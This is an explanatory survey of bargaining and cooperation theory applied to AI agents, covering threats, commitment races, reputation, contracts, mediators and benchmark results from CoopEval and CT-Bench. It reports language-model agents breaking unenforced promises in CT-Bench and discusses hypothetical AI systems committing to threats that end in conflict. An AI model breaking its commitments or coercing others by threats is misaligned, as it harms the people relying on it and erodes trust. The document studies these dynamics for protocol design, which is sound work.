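In the price example, the Nash solution is 70 because both agents get 0 without a deal. Suppose the seller could sabotage the buyer if talks fail, which would cost the buyer 20 and the seller 5. The disagreement payoffs are then −20 and −5, so a deal makes the agents 85 better off in total, and the Nash solution gives each half of that. The buyer ends up with −20 + 42.5 = 22.5 and the seller with −5 + 42.5 = 37.5. The price rises from 70 to 77.5, so the seller gains 7.5 from the threat without carrying it out.

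If *s* and *b* are the disagreement payoffs of the seller and the buyer, the seller's payoff is 30 + (*s* − *b*)/2. A threat therefore raises an agent's payoff if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the agent. If the sabotage cost the seller 25 instead of 5, the threat would lower the seller's payoff to 27.5. The buyer can also threaten back. If carrying out its threat would cost the seller 12 and the buyer 2, the price falls from 77.5 to 72.5.

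In Nash's 1953 model, each agent first chooses a threat, and both see the choices. Then each demands a payoff. If the demands are feasible together, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both threats take effect. Many pairs of demands are in equilibrium, so the model needs a further argument to single out one. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce develop a suggestion Nash made about this but didn't pursue.

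The model assumes that agents have to carry out their threats. Without that assumption, the seller's threat is empty, because carrying it out after the talks have failed would cost the seller 5 and gain it nothing. Abreu and Pearce find enforcement much less of a problem in repeated games, where later rounds can give an agent a reason to follow through. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) study agents that can't bind themselves at all, and find that an aggressor becomes far more powerful if it can take a visible action that only risks a war. The seller might be unwilling to pay 5 for certain, but an action with a one-in-ten chance of the same damage costs it only 0.5 on average. They also find that a continuous stream of payments appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum, because an aggressor that already has its money has less to lose by attacking.

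The threat itself only moves 7.5 from the buyer to the seller. But the seller would pay up to 7.5 to acquire the means of sabotage, the buyer would pay up to 7.5 for protection, and neither expense adds anything to the 60. The threat also increases the losses if the talks fail for some other reason, such as a misjudged bluff.

### Committing to a demand

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, took a tactical approach to bargaining, and the tactic most associated with him is deliberately limiting one's own options. For example, the buyer could sign a contract to pay a third party 60 if it ever buys the good for more than 45. Any higher price would then leave the buyer worse off than no deal. A seller that sees the contract has to choose between 45 and no deal, so it accepts 45. The buyer gains by making its own options worse, provided that the third party won't release it from the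 contract for a small fee.

But both agents can do this. Suppose each can commit to getting 45 of the 60, which requires a price of 85 for the seller and 55 for the buyer. The table lists the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | 30, 30 | 15, 45 |
| Seller commits to 45 | 45, 15 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. If the seller sees that the buyer has committed, its best response is to give in. If neither can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each commits half the time. They then clash in a quarter of negotiations, and each averages 22.5 instead of 30.

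### The race to commit first

Since the agent that commits first gets 45, each agent wants to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless its reputation is at stake. The order of commitments depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own choice, even if it only works out the commitment by studying the other's program.

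The race to commit first rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. Years later they meet and end up at war. In the earlier computer example, the two solutions differ by only about half an hour out of ten hours of computer time.

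Kokotajlo argues that agents may make such commitments before they are clever enough to foresee the problem and choose better ones. Agents would collectively benefit from learning more first, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. Costly fights are rare among people, but he argues that people can't bind themselves nearly as well as a program that can rewrite its own code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He gives the example of a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until she got candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

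In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Samin (2024) thinks that capable agents will avoid the race to commit first. An agent doesn't have to treat a commitment differently because it came first, and if its policy makes every unfair commitment unprofitable, others have no reason to rush. A commenter on the post objects that the situation is symmetric, since targets want to fix a policy of resisting and threateners a policy of threatening, each forcing the other side to adapt. Some asymmetry has to break the tie. It might favour targets, for instance if they cooperate with each other, but other asymmetries could favour the threatener.

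*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was at first a more confident reply, arguing that an agent can escape the other's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made only a narrower claim, that the proposed scheme can stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating. This narrower aim seems more useful for a protocol, because a protocol can't stop developers from fixing their agents' demands before the talks begin.

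### Pretending to be stubborn

An agent that can't bind itself may still gain by appearing bound. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each agent has some chance of being irrationally stubborn. A stubborn agent always demands the same share and never accepts less, and a rational agent can imitate it.

Suppose each agent in the price example demands 45 and has a 10% chance of being stubborn. Either can end the talks at any moment by giving in, which leaves it with 15. Both discount future gains at 10% an hour. A rational agent wants to hold out just long enough for the other to give in, so in equilibrium neither can be certain when the other will give in.

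The rate of concession follows from comparing the cost and benefit of waiting a little longer. For every hour that the buyer holds out, it loses 10% of the 15 that it could have had at once, or 1.5. If the seller gives in, the buyer gets 45 instead of 15, so it gains 30. If the seller gives in at a rate of λ per hour, the buyer is indifferent between waiting and yielding when

30 × λ = 1.5

so λ is 0.05, or 5% an hour. If the seller gave in more slowly, the buyer would yield immediately, and if it gave in faster, the buyer would wait. The same argument fixes the buyer's rate at 5% an hour. In general, an agent's rate of concession is *r* × *y* / (*d* − *y*), where *r* is its partner's discount rate, *y* is what the partner gets by yielding, and *d* is what the partner demands.

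The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be one of the stubborn ones.

| Hours | Chance that an agent has given in, if its partner hasn't | Chance that it is stubborn, if it hasn't given in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 12 | 45% | 18% |
| 24 | 70% | 33% |
| 36 | 83% | 60% |
| 46 | 90% | 100% |

After about 46 hours, every rational agent has conceded. Both agents must reach this point at the same time. If the seller reached it earlier, a rational buyer would concede at that moment, and a rational seller that foresaw this would stop conceding just before then.

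A rational agent is indifferent between the times at which it might yield, including the start, when it would get 15. Each rational agent therefore expects only 15, or 25% of the gain, and half of the 60 is lost. The loss comes almost entirely from delay, because the talks fail for good only when both agents are stubborn, which happens 1% of the time.

This result changes considerably if the seller demands 36 while the buyer still demands 45. The buyer now loses less by yielding, so the seller has to concede faster to keep the buyer indifferent. A rational seller would certainly have conceded by hour 20, and a rational buyer by hour 32. For both to reach that point together, the buyer must give in at the start with 58% probability. The seller's expected payoff rises from 15 to about 27, and a rational buyer's from 15 to 24. A moderate demand is stronger than a greedy one because an agent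 that keeps insisting on it convinces its partner sooner that it won't yield.

Delay also shrinks as stubborn agents become rarer. With the demands of 36 and 45, the buyer gives in at once 82% of the time if only 1% of agents on each side are stubborn. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the share of stubborn agents approaches zero, except when the two sides are exactly matched. If stubborn agents make a wide enough range of demands, rational agents imitate demands that are almost compatible and split the gain according to how patient they are. Equally patient agents then trade at about 70, as in Rubinstein's protocol with fast rounds.

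If both sides can imitate only the demand for 45 and are otherwise identical, neither has to yield first, and half the gain is lost no matter how rare stubbornness is. This exception could matter for software, because two copies of the same agent might be matched in this way.

The theory has some experimental support. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had people play the game with stubborn types added. The participants imitated those types, broadly as the model predicts.

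### What the offer rules can no longer do

In Rubinstein's protocol, details of timing matter even when rounds are very short. Suppose both agents are equally impatient, but the buyer's counteroffers take two milliseconds and the seller's take one. The seller then gets two thirds of the gain, and the price is 80. Levin (2006) explains in his lecture notes, *Bargaining and Reputation*, that such details were critical in the models that followed Rubinstein's.

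Abreu and Gul find that this dependence disappears once either agent might be stubborn. If both agents can make offers frequently, the outcome is nearly the same whether they alternate, speak at the same time or follow an irregular schedule. If the buyer offers a compromise of 70, for example, it reveals that it is rational, while the seller may still be stubborn. The seller can keep pretending to be stubborn, and the buyer soon accepts the seller's original demand because it cannot credibly wait. Offering a compromise is therefore almost the same as giving in, so under any schedule each agent can only hold out or give in.

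The result depends on how patient the agents are and, when several demands are possible, on who announces a position first. It can also fail if a stubborn agent demands 45 but would secretly accept 36, because an offer of 36 would then distinguish it from a rational agent that is holding out for more.

Protocol designers can reduce the loss from stubbornness if they can get both sides to demand less. If both sides held out for 36 instead of 45, they would lose a fifth of the gain instead of half. Publishing a recommended price might lower demands if developers of stubborn agents choose demands closer to it, though the model doesn't explain where stubborn demands come from. Adjusting the turn order is a poor remedy, and making both sides lose more from delay doesn't help. With demands of 45, if both discount rates double, the agents concede twice as fast, but the gain also shrinks twice as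 fast, so they still lose half of it.

### Fixing the disagreement payoffs

The protocol can guard against threats of sabotage by recording the disagreement payoffs before the talks and using only those figures to select the agreement. If both recorded payoffs are 0, the price is 70 whatever the seller threatens to do. This works only if the agents accept the protocol's choice. A seller can still demand a separate payment from the buyer by threatening sabotage, so the protocol also needs some way to punish threats made outside it.

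Records can also go out of date. Suppose that during the talks the buyer finds the same good elsewhere for 65. It would now gain 35 by leaving, so it won't pay 70, and if the protocol can't adjust the price, the agents lose a sale that could still benefit both. But if agents may update their records, the protocol has to distinguish a real alternative from a threat. A comment on Samin's post suggests a test: a warning isn't a threat if carrying it out leaves the agent no worse off than if it had never given the warning. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments passes this test, but the seller that pays 5 for sabotage doesn't.

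Honest agents may still disagree about what counts as the starting point. Suppose the seller already gives the buyer a discount worth 20 on other goods, and would end it if the talks failed. The seller regards the discount as a favour that it may withdraw, so it thinks the disagreement payoffs are −20 for the buyer and 20 for itself, and the fair price is 90. The buyer regards the discount as part of the existing relationship, so it thinks the fair price is 70. If the agents have to fix the disagreement payoffs in advance, they will still have this dispute, but they will have it earlier, when they may have less at stake.

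### Refusing to give in

A buyer that never gives in to threats leaves the seller no reason to make them, as long as the seller knows this before committing to one. If the seller demands 77.5, giving in earns the buyer 22.5. Refusing earns the buyer 30 if the seller backs down to 70 and −20 if the seller carries out the sabotage. In a single negotiation, the buyer should therefore refuse only if the chance of sabotage is below 15%. A known policy of refusal may lower that chance, but not for a seller that really is stubborn or that committed before it learned about the policy.

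Threateners also have a reason to seem unresponsive to incentives, because others will then give way to them as they would to a boulder. A comment on Samin's post points out that a company can exploit this by sending a representative with no authority to change the terms. Samin's answer is that an agent should ask why the obstacle is there. It should avoid a natural boulder but not one that somebody rolled to make it swerve. This is sensible advice if the agent can find out how the obstacle got there, but strangers in a marketplace often can't.

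Refusal does the most harm when the other side isn't threatening anyone. Suppose the seller and buyer honestly disagree about the fair price, with the seller thinking it is 70 and the buyer 65. If each refuses the other's price as an attempt at exploitation, they lose the whole gain of 60 from trading over a difference of 5. Agents that can read each other's decision programs can also agree in advance on less harmful ways to carry out threats.

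### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Samin describes a less drastic policy, which comes from Yudkowsky's fiction. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better to be fair. If the proposer's fair share is 30 and it tries to keep 40, the responder accepts slightly less than 75% (30/40) of the time. At 74%, the proposer expects 29.6, less than the 30 it would have got from a fair offer.

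| Proposer keeps | Responder gets | Accept less often than | Responder's expected payoff at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Always accept | 30 |
| 36 | 24 | 83% | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| 45 | 15 | 67% | 10 |
| 54 | 6 | 56% | 3.3 |

A responder that always refused these unfair offers would get nothing from them. Another rule, suggested in the comments, is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. This rule also makes a fair offer the proposer's best choice, but the responder would accept an offer of 20 only a third of the time.

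People do something similar. *Ultimatum game*, a reference article on the one-offer game, reports that people almost always accept half and reject lower offers increasingly often. Some groups reject more often than Samin's rule requires. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, Kenyan farmers rejected almost half of the offers of 30%, whereas the rule would reject slightly more than 29% of them. Language models also seem to be influenced by the prospect of rejection. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that the models' seemingly altruistic offers reflected the risk of refusal.

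The same policy works against threats of sabotage. If the seller demands 77.5, it gets 37.5 when the buyer gives in and −5 when it carries out the threat. Its expected payoff is below 30 as long as the buyer gives in less than about 82% of the time. At 82%, the buyer expects nearly 15, compared with −20 if it always refused and the seller always followed through.

The buyer can set these odds only if it knows what the seller gains. At a price of 80, a seller with a cost of 40 keeps 40 of the total gain of 60. But if its cost were 60, the total gain would be only 40 and 80 would be the fair price. A greedy seller can therefore appear fair by claiming a higher cost. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse all threats, which brings back the losses caused by refusal.

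The policy also assumes that a refusal is final. Suppose the seller first tries to keep 40 and, if the buyer refuses, offers an even split. The seller then expects about 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30 = 37.5, which is more than the 30 it would get by offering an even split at the start. Samin suggests refusing every early offer and making counteroffers until the other side reaches its best offer, then applying the policy's acceptance odds to that offer. But it may be hard to tell which offer is the last. A protocol could solve this by ending the talks after one refusal, but then the agents couldn't return to a deal when they learn something new.

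The other side must also believe the stated odds. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes telling his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible result of his annual review: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private and stayed. He had offered to fix the random draw in advance in a way his boss could check, but the company didn't think it necessary. Agents whose owners don't know each other would need such a check, because an agent that rolls the die unseen can ignore the result and accept whenever accepting benefits it.

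One objection in the comments is that whoever commits first still has the advantage. A buyer could publish a schedule under which 45 is its fair share and it accepts any lower offer with a probability that leaves the seller with less than 15 on average. If the seller believes the buyer and cares only about its own payoff, it would offer 45. The rule protects a fair split only if the agents have some other reason to regard that split as fair.

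When the agents honestly disagree about what is fair, the rule wastes fewer deals than outright refusal, but it still wastes some. If the seller offers 70, a buyer that thinks 65 is fair believes the seller should get 25 rather than 30. The buyer accepts slightly less than 25/30 of the time, so the agents lose slightly more than one deal in six, or about 10 of the 60 on average. The loss grows with the disagreement. If each agent thinks it deserves 45, the responder accepts the proposer's favourite split only a third of the time, and they lose 40 on average. That is more than the 30 they would lose to delay in the symmetric case of Abreu and Gul's model.

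The agents can reduce the waste if each gives up some of its claim. Under the earlier proposal that each agent get what the other thinks it deserves, the buyer would get 30 and the seller 25. They can reach those payoffs on average by agreeing on a price of 67.27 and a lottery that cancels the sale one time in twelve. This cuts the loss from 10 to 5. By the principle in Yudkowsky's original post, however, the lottery should cancel the sale slightly more often, to discourage exaggeration.

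## Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Promises alone don't remove the incentive to defect, and neither does letting one agent commit first. If A binds itself to cooperate, B still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can each make cooperation the better choice.

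### A price on defection

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects while its partner cooperates must pay the partner an amount *t*. An outside party enforces the contract by watching what the agents do and transferring the payment. The table shows the payoffs when *t* is 1.5, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
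| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if *t* is more than 1, so mutual cooperation becomes the only Nash equilibrium. Neither agent pays the other when both cooperate.

The agents also have a reason to sign, because they get 2 each if both sign, but if either refuses, they play the original game and get 1 each. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this contract to introduce "formal contracts", in a game where every payoff is 3 lower. Formal contracts change the agents' rewards but leave them free to choose any action.

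A contract can bind an agent to an action, but no agent will sign one that makes it worse off. In one test game, an ambulance is stuck behind a line of cars where two lanes merge. For every moment of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and each car loses 1. Letting the ambulance through is best overall, but it delays the cars and brings them nothing, so they will agree only if the ambulance pays them.

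The agents must commit to the payments before they act. Other researchers have tried "gifting", in which an agent can give away some of its reward at any time. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. An agent that has already benefited from its partner's cooperation has no reason to pay for it.

The enforcer also has to know who defected, though sometimes it can tell from the result without a record of every action. And the agents need something they can transfer that both of them value, which is easy with money but harder with an heirloom that only one of them cares about.

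### Who proposes and who has to sign

In Christoffersen and colleagues' protocol, one agent proposes a contract and any agent can veto it. They prove that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, and everyone can see the state of the game, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff. The argument has three steps:

1. Each of the other agents must get at least what it would get without a contract, or it will refuse. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total minus those amounts.
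2. Some contract gives the proposer exactly that much, by punishing every departure from the best joint plan and charging the others a fee for signing.
3. The proposer picks such a contract because nothing else pays it more, and the contract works only if the agents follow the best joint plan.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total payoff is 4, and B gets 1 without a contract. A can therefore propose a contract that includes the penalty for defection and charges B a signing fee of 1. Both cooperate, and A ends up with 3 while B ends up with 1, the same as without a contract. The split is as uneven as in the one-price protocol, for the same reason.

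Christoffersen and colleagues show that letting several agents propose contracts, which might seem fairer, can lead to inefficient equilibria. An agent may use its own contract to steer the game towards a position where it would lose less by refusing the next agent's contract, and so can charge more for accepting it. They suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of the payments, though this may reduce efficiency. For two agents in a symmetric dilemma, forbidding signing fees is a simpler remedy and leaves each agent with a payoff of 2.

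The right to veto matters as much as the right to propose. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that binding promises of payment don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each agent can make them without the other's consent.

The problem is clearest when defecting alone earns 3.5 instead of 3. A can then promise to pay B slightly more than 1 for cooperating, and defect itself. B cooperates because the payment is more than the 1 it would get by defecting, and A keeps almost 2.5. If B has made promises of its own, A can cancel them by promising to hand back whatever B pays. Each agent can therefore secure almost 2.5 whatever the other promises. But mutual cooperation earns them only 4 in total, too little for both to get that much.

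With the original payoff of 3, A gets just under 2 from the same trick, which is no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. One-sided promises can then work, but only if each agent promises exactly 1 and cooperates even though it would get as much by defecting.

A contract that needs both signatures prevents the trick, because A can't change its own obligations and still hold B to the contract. But if the agents sign simultaneously, each may refuse because it expects the other to refuse. One signature alone has no effect, so neither loses by refusing, and each gets 1. The protocol can remove this equilibrium by binding A to its own proposal, so that B knows its answer alone decides whether the contract takes effect.

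### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues tested formal contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error, each trying to raise its own reward. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the ambulance problem and Cleanup, where agents eat apples that grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract in Cleanup set a payment of between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, and the other agents jointly paid it.

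In the prisoner's dilemma, only agents with contracts reached the best possible total payoff in all three group sizes. Gifting didn't help agents without contracts.

Larger games of Cleanup were harder because an agent had to choose which contracts to propose while the others were still learning how to respond, so it could settle on a poor contract early. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. For the first nine tenths, the agents played under random contracts. The researchers then froze that behaviour and trained the agents only to propose and accept contracts. With this change, the agents in the more complex games nearly always did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise the group's total reward. The exception was a two-agent apple-gathering game with so much room that the agents hardly got in each other's way.

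The central controller often falls short of the best possible total because the number of joint actions it must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents, so matching it is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also wrote the contract templates by hand and left the agents to choose a single number. The payments were part of the agents' rewards, so no agent could refuse to pay.

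### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule and acts for any agent that chooses to delegate its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, the right rule is to cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the one that delegates if the other does not. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate. The table shows A's payoffs.

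| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good for A as any other choice, whatever B does, and it beats defecting if B also delegates. A can't cheat an agent that has delegated, because if A defects, the mediator does too. A mediator that cooperated for a lone delegate would be useless, since A could defect against it and get a payoff of 3.

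The mediator needs no money and no power to punish, but the agents have to give it control of their actions and trust it to follow its rule. It also can't compensate anyone, so in the ambulance problem the cars would have no reason to delegate to a mediator that made them wait. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

### The prospect of another round

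Agents that expect to meet again may not need an outside party. Suppose that after each round, two agents play another with probability *δ*. Suppose also that both follow a strategy called grim trigger, under which an agent cooperates until either one defects, and then defects in every later round.

If A cooperates throughout, it expects

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)

If it defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, which comes to

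3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it has no advantage if the agents expect at least one more round on average. When *δ* is 0.8, they expect four more, so cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7.

The threat to defect forever is credible because, once both agents expect defection, neither can do better by cooperating alone. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, but so is defecting in every round from the start. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

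The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, because they would have no later cooperation to lose. They would then defect in the round before it too, because nothing they did there could change what happens in the last round. The same reasoning works back to the first round.

In ordinary trade, the price affects how easily repetition can sustain honesty. Suppose the earlier seller, with a cost of 40, and buyer, with a value of 100, now trade repeatedly at a price *p* and stop forever if either cheats. The buyer gains 100 − *p* from each honest sale, or 100 once by not paying, so it stays honest if *δ*, the chance of another sale, is at least *p*/100. The seller gains *p* − 40 from each honest sale, or *p* once by not shipping, so it stays honest if *δ* is at least 40/*p*. At the even split of 70, *δ* must be at least 70%, because the buyer is more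 tempted to cheat than the seller. At a price of 63, about 63.5% is enough. If *δ* is 65%, an agreement at 63 can last while the seemingly fairer one at 70 collapses.

### What the next partner can see

Two agents in a large marketplace may never meet again, but each will meet others. If A cheats B and A's next partner doesn't know about it, A gains 1 and loses nothing. If the next partner can see what A did and defects in response, the calculation is the same as for repetition, except that *δ* is now the chance that A plays another round with anyone.

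It matters how much of an agent's history its partners can see. Suppose they see only whether it defected. When C meets A, who cheated B, C is supposed to punish A by defecting. But C's next partner, D, then sees a defection on C's record and can't tell C from a cheat. If D punishes C, C would have done better to cooperate with A. And if everyone cooperates with A despite the cheating, no agent has a reason to be honest.

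The solution is to judge a defection by whom it was against. Agents start in good standing and lose it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Two agents cooperate when both are in good standing and defect otherwise. C can then punish A without damaging its own record. To apply this rule, D needs to know what C did, what A had done before, and sometimes what A's earlier partners had done.

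Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every agent than some other outcome, then each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium where the agents get the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this also requires a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller kind of record. With only the partners' own records, the proof still gives a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats the agents would rather not carry out.

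The proof extends the idea of grim trigger. With contracts, for example, every agent proposes the same good contract, approves no other, and returns to the old equilibrium if anything else happens. This shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the dilemmas studied also have an equilibrium in which everyone refuses the contract and defects.

### Six language models in four dilemmas

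The theorem treats the four mechanisms as equals, but Tewolde and colleagues found large differences when they tested them on language models. Their benchmark, CoopEval, uses four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are the same as above.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the agent that named it and minus 2 for the other. Both could get 5, but naming 4 against 5 brings 6, and this undercutting leads down to 2.
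- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If both defect, they get 4 each.
- **Public goods game:** three agents decide whether to pay into a common pool.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. In the tests of repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds.

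The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each model proposed one, and all of them then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it, while each player chose individually whether to delegate to a winning mediator. A contract specified, for each action, how much an agent taking that action would receive from the others or pay to them.

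The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when all of them defect and 100% is the payoff when all of them cooperate. The last column gives the result after a simulated selection process that started with equal numbers of each model and let those with higher payoffs spread over 1,000 steps. The researchers couldn't apply this process to reputation, where partners change every round.

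| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
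| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection eliminated it. With a contract, a mediator or repetition, selection instead favoured models that cooperated. The models seem to have cooperated because it benefited them. Self-interest was also the most common reason they gave for their choices, according to another model that classified their reasoning.

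Contracts did best on average, but repetition beat them in the trust game, where most models struggled to write a good contract. Only 50% to 67% of those models' proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 83% of Claude's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of all proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did.

A bad proposal did little harm as long as a better one won the vote. The models usually approved at least one proposal unanimously, and they signed the winning contract even more often. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. Once selection had reduced the share of such models, mediators worked as well as contracts.

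The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. In theory, the fuller record should help, but the models cooperated less when they had it, perhaps because they processed the long histories poorly. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which removes the reason to build a record of cooperation.

Contracts also produced some unequal outcomes that don't show in the averages. Gemini without reasoning got 114% of the cooperative gain, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude got 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. A contract lets agents transfer payoffs as well as create them, so an agent that signs carelessly can end up worse off than with no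 agreement.

These results support contracts and mediators for agents that can understand them, but the exact ranking is less certain. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so they rely on totals across more than 50,000 decisions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and enforcement was perfect and free. The selection process could only choose among those models, so it provides little evidence about agents built specifically to exploit the others.

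### Contracts in code and in plain language

A CoopEval contract is just a list of numbers. Most real agreements have to specify who will do what and when, so they can be vague or incomplete. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests such agreements with CT-Bench, a board game for two language-model agents.

The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the colour of the square they enter. Red has 14 red chips and Blue has 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing. Each can score 70 by taking the shortest route.

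In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips and can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. Nothing forces them to keep these promises. Across six models, players broke 32% of them when they came due, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Before the first move, the players could spend up to eight turns negotiating one of three types of enforced contract:

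- **Code:** the players agree which squares each will pay for. A separate model, the judge, turns their agreement into a structured record, both players confirm it, and a program carries out the payments. A player that can't pay scores zero.
- **Plain language:** the players negotiate the same kind of agreement, but nobody converts it into code. Whenever a player wants to move, the judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
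- **Points:** the players agree how many points, up to 20, each will give the other if it reaches the goal. A program enforces this too.

Both players could finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, and neither could on another 20. On the other 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed help. Each model played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish.

| Contract | Share of the best joint score | Both players finish | Both beat their score without cooperation (unequal boards only) |
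|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Plain language | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Code | 89% | 79% | 6% |

Contracts in code closed about half the gap between the score without a contract and the best possible score. The shares in the first column overstate cooperation, because Red alone can earn up to half of the best joint score on the unequal boards. In another version of the game, where players could swap chips on the spot, contracts in code raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. This fits the theory, since agents that trade simultaneously have less need for a contract.

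Plain-language contracts did worst on the boards where neither player could finish alone. With these contracts, both players reached the goal in 46% of games on those boards, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a contract in code. The judge doesn't seem to be the main cause. It made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, although this check doesn't cover moves it may have wrongly refused.

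Contracts in both forms also covered about the same amount, roughly 2.6 of the four squares the two players needed between them per game. The players had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with a contract in code, but only 1.4 with one in plain language. When they declined a deal, they gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time under plain language and 74% under code. Players with a plain-language contract seem to have overestimated how much it covered. A protocol could address this by checking, before the agents sign, whether the contract is enough for each of them to finish.

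#### When one agent is stronger

On the unequal boards, Red is in the stronger position because it can finish without Blue. With a contract in code, Blue's average score rose by 68%, while Red's didn't change significantly. A likely reason is that nearly half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. Each chip is worth 5 points to Red, so an even exchange doesn't help Red unless it also opens a shorter route. Blue, which would otherwise score nothing, gets nearly all the gain. Red could have asked Blue to pay for two squares in return for one, and both would have benefited.

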